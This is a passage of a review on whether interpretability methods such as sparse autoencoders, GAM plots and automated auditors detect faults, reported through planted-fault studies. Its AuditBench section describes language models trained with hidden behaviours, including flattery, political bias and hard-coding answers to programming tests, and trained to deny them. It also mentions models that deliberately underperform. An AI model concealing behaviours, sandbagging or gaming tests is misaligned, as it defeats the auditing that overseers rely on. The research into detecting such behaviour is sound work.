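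Two studies of language models suggest that being able to name an SAE's latents easily is weak evidence that the latents are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or allowed to change only slightly. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on common tests. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the restricted SAEs and 90% for the normal ones. In a test of editing facts in the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

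The most successful restricted version was only partly random. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allowed it to turn by up to 37°. A latent that starts at right angles to a meaningful direction can therefore still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When the directions could not move, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so training the directions has an effect that this measure can detect.

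Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of SAE they tried explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. This may be the most worrying result for anyone hoping to catch a rare but harmful pattern, although real activations may differ from the artificial ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

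In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing, and trained SAEs on their activations. In many settings, the descriptions of the latents scored about as well as those for the trained models. This may be because text itself consists of rare, distinct items, and even a random network preserves this structure in its activations.

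However, most latents in the random models responded to only one word or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. A latent with a simple, accurate label could therefore exist even if the model had never been trained, and we could not tell this from the label's accuracy.

### Comparisons with simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept, such as whether a text mentions a politician, directly from a network's activations. If SAEs isolate the concepts that a language model uses, classifiers built on a few latents should perform well compared with probes, especially when labelled examples are scarce.

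In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based classifiers on 113 tasks. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set with SAE-based classifiers added. They chose an SAE-based classifier for 14 tasks, but adding these classifiers slightly lowered average accuracy on new data. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

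They also used named latents to look for spurious patterns and labelling errors in the datasets, much as people hope to use GAM plots. They found some, but simple methods without an SAE found them too.

Newer designs have narrowed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) proposes an SAE that learns to stretch and shift the activations, then uses the same directions to detect latents and to rebuild the activations. On the SAEBench tests, it beat both earlier SAEs and the raw activations, but on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the gains were marginal. Noroozi and colleagues say that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objection about probes, which seems optimistic given those results.

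They also mention a better reply, that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labels, so somebody must already suspect the pattern. The reply is reasonable, but it means that SAEs suggest possible patterns, which people then have to check by other means. A more direct test of SAEs' value for inspection is whether they help people find faults that somebody has planted in a model.

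*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data in which the true features are known. Probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Some gap is expected because the probes were trained on the correct labels. But the result shows that the information was in the activations and that the SAE failed to isolate all of it.

### Models of images, games and particles

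Most of this evidence comes from language models and may not carry over to the weather model or to other scientific uses. Heap and colleagues mention that in models of chess games, unlike in their own language models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure when the models were trained than when their weights were random. They suggest that useful ideas in chess, unlike many words, are not simply rare items in the input, so a random network has less to pass on.

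*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) replaces each latent's single activity value in an image SAE with a map of where in the image the latent is active. When a handwritten digit moved across the frame, the same latents stayed active and their maps shifted. An ordinary SAE kept switching to different latents, so a reader would have needed several names for one digit. The learned function describes location in the image and, unlike the one in KAN-SAE, has no threshold or slope to inspect.

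*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) also compares an SAE with probes, using a model that analyses signals from neutrinos, nearly massless particles that rarely interact with matter. It reports that the SAE separated two kinds of detector activity, clean and auxiliary, which a standard method for finding the main directions of variation had merged. A probe could also predict from the activations how large the error in a neutrino's estimated direction would be, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for this. Someone who inspected the model one latent at a time could wrongly conclude that it held no information about its own errors.

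## Measuring whether inspection finds faults that are known to be there

The published reviews of pneumonia, intensive-care and credit models report the patterns that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many harmful patterns the reviewers missed, so their detection rate can't be calculated. In Münster, the team flagged 33 of 85 plots, which is consistent with different detection and false-alarm rates. If three plots were truly harmful and the team flagged all three, its detection rate was 100% and its false-alarm rate 37%. If 40 were harmful and it flagged 30 of them, the rates were 75% and 7%.

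### How many flags are right

Even a reviewer with a good detection rate can be wrong most of the time. Imagine a review of 85 curves, of which 3 are harmful. The reviewers flag 80% of the harmful curves and 20% of the harmless ones:

- true flags: 0.80 × 3 = 2.4
- false flags: 0.20 × 82 = 16.4

On average they raise 18.8 flags, and 2.4/18.8, or about one in eight, is right. In general, if a share π of the curves is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, then

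share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1−π)a).

Because harmful curves are rare, the share of flagged curves that are harmful depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Detecting every harmful curve would raise that share only from 13% to 15%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 37%.

The flags are still useful, since 18.8 curves picked at random would include only 0.7 harmful ones on average. The team can investigate the 19 or so flagged curves instead of all 85, or delete every flagged curve and lose about 16 harmless ones. Either way, it has only about an even chance of catching all three harmful curves (0.8³ = 51%, if it catches or misses each one independently).

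### Planting a fault

Researchers can measure both rates by inserting the faults themselves. They train a set of models and give some of them a known fault, either by corrupting the training data or by changing the finished model. Corrupting the data is more realistic, because training may spread the fault over several correlated curves. Changing the finished model lets them choose the exact size of the fault. To imitate the asthma pattern, they could pick a dangerous condition and, before training, relabel some of the patients who died with it as survivors, as if intensive care had saved them.

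The reviewers must not know which models have a planted defect or what kind to expect. They should also review models without a planted defect, to measure how often they raise false alarms. Some of these apparent false alarms could be correct, because a model trained on real hospital records may contain a natural fault.

A comparison group should get the data and the models' predictions but no curves. Without this group, researchers could credit the curves for faults that anyone could have found in a histogram. The experiment also needs many planted faults to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding 8 out of 10 gives a 95% interval of 49% to 94%, while finding 80 out of 100 gives 71% to 87%.

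### People looking for planted faults

Kaur and colleagues tested data scientists on planted faults, but included no clean models and no comparison group without a tool. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, added both for one of those faults, the replacement of missing ages with the average of 38. They recruited 80 people online and divided them among four displays. Each question showed a display for 1,000 people from the census data, and participants had to say whether the data contained the fault. The researchers also trained an algorithm to answer from the same information.

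| Display | People's accuracy (95% interval) | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GAM contributions | 64.4% ± 7.2 | 100% |
| SHAP | 67.4% ± 11.5 | 100% |
| LIME (fits a simple model around each prediction) | 48.0% ± 5.4 | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% ± 5.2 | 67.3% |

The group shown GAM contributions did 24 percentage points better than the group shown only predictions, which is fairly good evidence that GAM displays help people find this kind of fault. Part of that gap may come from an unusually weak comparison group. If half the datasets had the fault, guessing would have scored 50%. The algorithm's perfect score shows that the GAM display contained all the information needed for a correct answer, but most people did not extract it.

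Accuracy also combines the two rates that matter, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With half the datasets faulty, an accuracy of 64.4% could mean that people detected 80% of the faults with a false-alarm rate of 51%, or 49% of the faults with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The participants also knew what kind of fault to look for, because they had practised on 15 examples with feedback. A hospital's reviewers usually have no such examples of the fault they need to find.

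In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested people who had not been warned of a fault, but they used image models instead of GAMs. They added a signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one category, so the model learned to use it as a shortcut. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

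In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and the rest saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of important pixels (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
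| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to conclusively reject the faulty models. That is fair, since pixel maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. People without explanations rated the faulty model as highly as the normal one, so the explanations seem to have made people less sure of the model without showing them what was wrong.

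The pixel maps also pointed to the tag when the model did not use it. In one test on dog breeds, maps were scored against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. For a simple type of map, the faulty model scored 0.71 and the normal model, which did not use the tag, scored 0.76. A GAM's plots can't mislead in this way, because an input that the model does not use has a flat curve.

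*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanation methods may reveal unknown spurious signals. It compares explanations from models with and without the signal. A difference shows that the explanations contain some evidence of the signal, but a reviewer with only one model can't make that comparison.

### Language models that read the curves

Software could review every curve without tiring. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia EBM as text, listing each curve's intervals with a height and error bounds for each. GPT-4 described the curves one at a time, noted anything surprising, and then ranked the surprises across the model.

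GPT-4 named six inputs as the most surprising: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, sodium, creatinine and the percentage of immature white blood cells. It pointed out that the albumin curve included negative values, which are impossible, and suggested that aggressive treatment might explain the falling risk at very high creatinine levels. Asthma wasn't on the list, so if this EBM had an asthma term, as the 2015 model did, GPT-4 left out the best-known harmful pattern in these data.

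GPT-4 also made a serious mistake that the researchers marked as correct. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it read the correct value, 0.29, from the age curve but converted it into a 57.2% chance of death without adding the intercept. Adding an intercept of about −2.10 gives a score of −1.81 and a risk of about 14%.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues measured some of these skills in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*. On curves from six datasets, GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. The older GPT-3.5 got 3 of 75 and 9 of 31. GPT-4 also recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves (those that only rise or only fall), but wrongly classified 9 of 50 other curves as monotone. Most of those nine were nearly monotone, so a reader who relied on GPT-4 to check a credit model might miss a small dip that could affect many borrowers.

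Bordt and colleagues came close to planting faults when they inverted curves in two models and asked GPT-4 to interpret them. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 described the altered curve accurately and called it counterintuitive. In a model that identifies a species of iris, they inverted every curve. GPT-4 reported, in line with the inverted curves, that the species tends to have longer and wider petals, which is the opposite of the truth. It recommended further checks but did not say that anything looked wrong. GPT-4 clearly recognised the fault in only one of the two models, and two examples are too few to estimate a detection rate.

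In the most telling test of false alarms, Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what was surprising about a pneumonia GAM without showing it the model. GPT-3.5 invented five surprises, with explanations, while GPT-4 replied that it couldn't see a model. Published descriptions of the pneumonia data create a subtler problem, since a language model could repeat a known finding without detecting it in the curves.

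### Thirty-two stroke models

These language models are far behind today's. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a design that meets most of the requirements for a planted-fault experiment. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models, two each of four kinds, which predicted either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. From each clean model they made three flawed copies by changing the score:

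- *Underestimated subgroup*: the score was 1 lower for patients with a particular combination of characteristics, such as women with a certain loss of vision.
- *Reversed risk factor*: an established danger, such as age or drowsiness, lowered the predicted risk.
- *Implausible step*: the score jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could enter made-up patients and see the resulting scores, but it could not see the models' curves or weights. Its instructions named the three types of problem without saying that anyone had planted them.

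| Kind of model | Flawed-copy runs that found the flaw | Average number of problems listed per run |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| EBM | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

Inspection found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so we should count them as one result per model. That gives 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

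The false-alarm results are much worse. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. If one in ten real models had a flaw like these, then out of 100 models the auditor would catch nearly all 10 flawed ones but also report problems in about 79 of the 90 clean ones. Only about one in nine of the models it flagged would be flawed.

Liu and Yang fixed a test in advance, and 60% of the 1,089 reported problems they could check failed it. For steps and subgroups, the test required an effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Most of the failures described something real but small, such as one of the many steps in an EBM's curves. A later analysis could not find 15% of the checkable problems in the model. The order of the list helps, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But nearly every clean model also got a list of problems, and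 a user can't tell from the first item whether the model has a serious flaw.

The planted flaws were also large. A change of 1 in the score multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7. In the pneumonia data, asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, a change of only 0.22. The auditor missed the smallest reversal, which was of a risk factor with an average effect of 0.29. The 96% detection rate is therefore weak evidence that inspection would find patterns as small as the asthma one, which could still be dangerous in use.

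Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that queried the models, and it found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the program, because they designed it around the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Neither test shows how well an auditor would do with an unexpected kind of flaw.

The experiment also doesn't show how much an EBM's curves would help, because the auditor never used them. It does show that a reviewer can find large faults in any of these models just by querying them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models with a calculator audited simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights. They did equally well with and without access to the weights, and about as well as carefully designed scripts.

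A surprising pattern in a model may be neither a fault nor a discovery. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models, and only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have also planted faults in language models to test whether SAEs help find them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on examples of the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

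An automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the most active latents at each position in the text, and discarded positions whose latents shared no theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool helped little with any of the training methods. The best tools needed no access to the model's activations. One of these tools raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to continue as plain text.

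The SAE did help in some cases. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and had been given the milder training against confessing this. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed active latents for regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that only prompted the model.

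Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. In this model, the SAE showed latents related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't work out what the model was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might make better use of the SAE.

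The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that develops a harmful behaviour by accident.

AuditBench doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because every model the investigator examined had a planted behaviour. A run could count as successful even if it included nine wrong guesses. Prompting also isn't always enough to find a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier test in which human auditors with ordinary access, but no view of the models' internals, could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. In another test, three of four teams found a hidden objective.

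AuditBench used ordinary SAEs, which have no learned curves. Cheon's weather SAE and Alves and Vicente's KAN language model have learned curves, but neither study asked a reviewer to find a planted fault.

### A language model with known parts

An SAE can help a reviewer only if its latents match what the network uses. In most language models nobody can check this, because nobody knows what the network uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model where this is known. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 units, but only the 8 most active can contribute to the layer's output at any position in the text. That output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, each scaled by its unit's activity.

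They trained an SAE to rebuild the output of one of these layers, with the same number of latents and the same limit of eight active ones. This gave it an ideal chance to recover the true directions. For each true direction uᵢ, they found the closest learned direction rⱼ and averaged the cosine similarities:

score = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ).

A perfect match would score 1. The SAE scored 0.465, although its normalised reconstruction error was only 3.8%. This average cosine is well below the usual cut-off of 0.7 and corresponds to an angle of about 62° from the true direction. Changing the number of active latents or the type of SAE didn't raise the score above 0.469.

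A related method, the transcoder, did better, scoring 0.709 with a reconstruction error of 1%. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it has to imitate the layer's calculation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can rebuild activations accurately using directions that the network doesn't use, while a transcoder has less freedom to do so.

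The experiment measures how well each method recovers a network's parts, not whether anyone can find a fault in them, and a larger model trained on more varied text might give different results. But the experiment would be a good setting for a planted-fault test. Researchers could alter a single unit, so they would know exactly what the fault was, and then see whether a reviewer with an SAE or a transcoder finds the fault more often than one who can only prompt the model.
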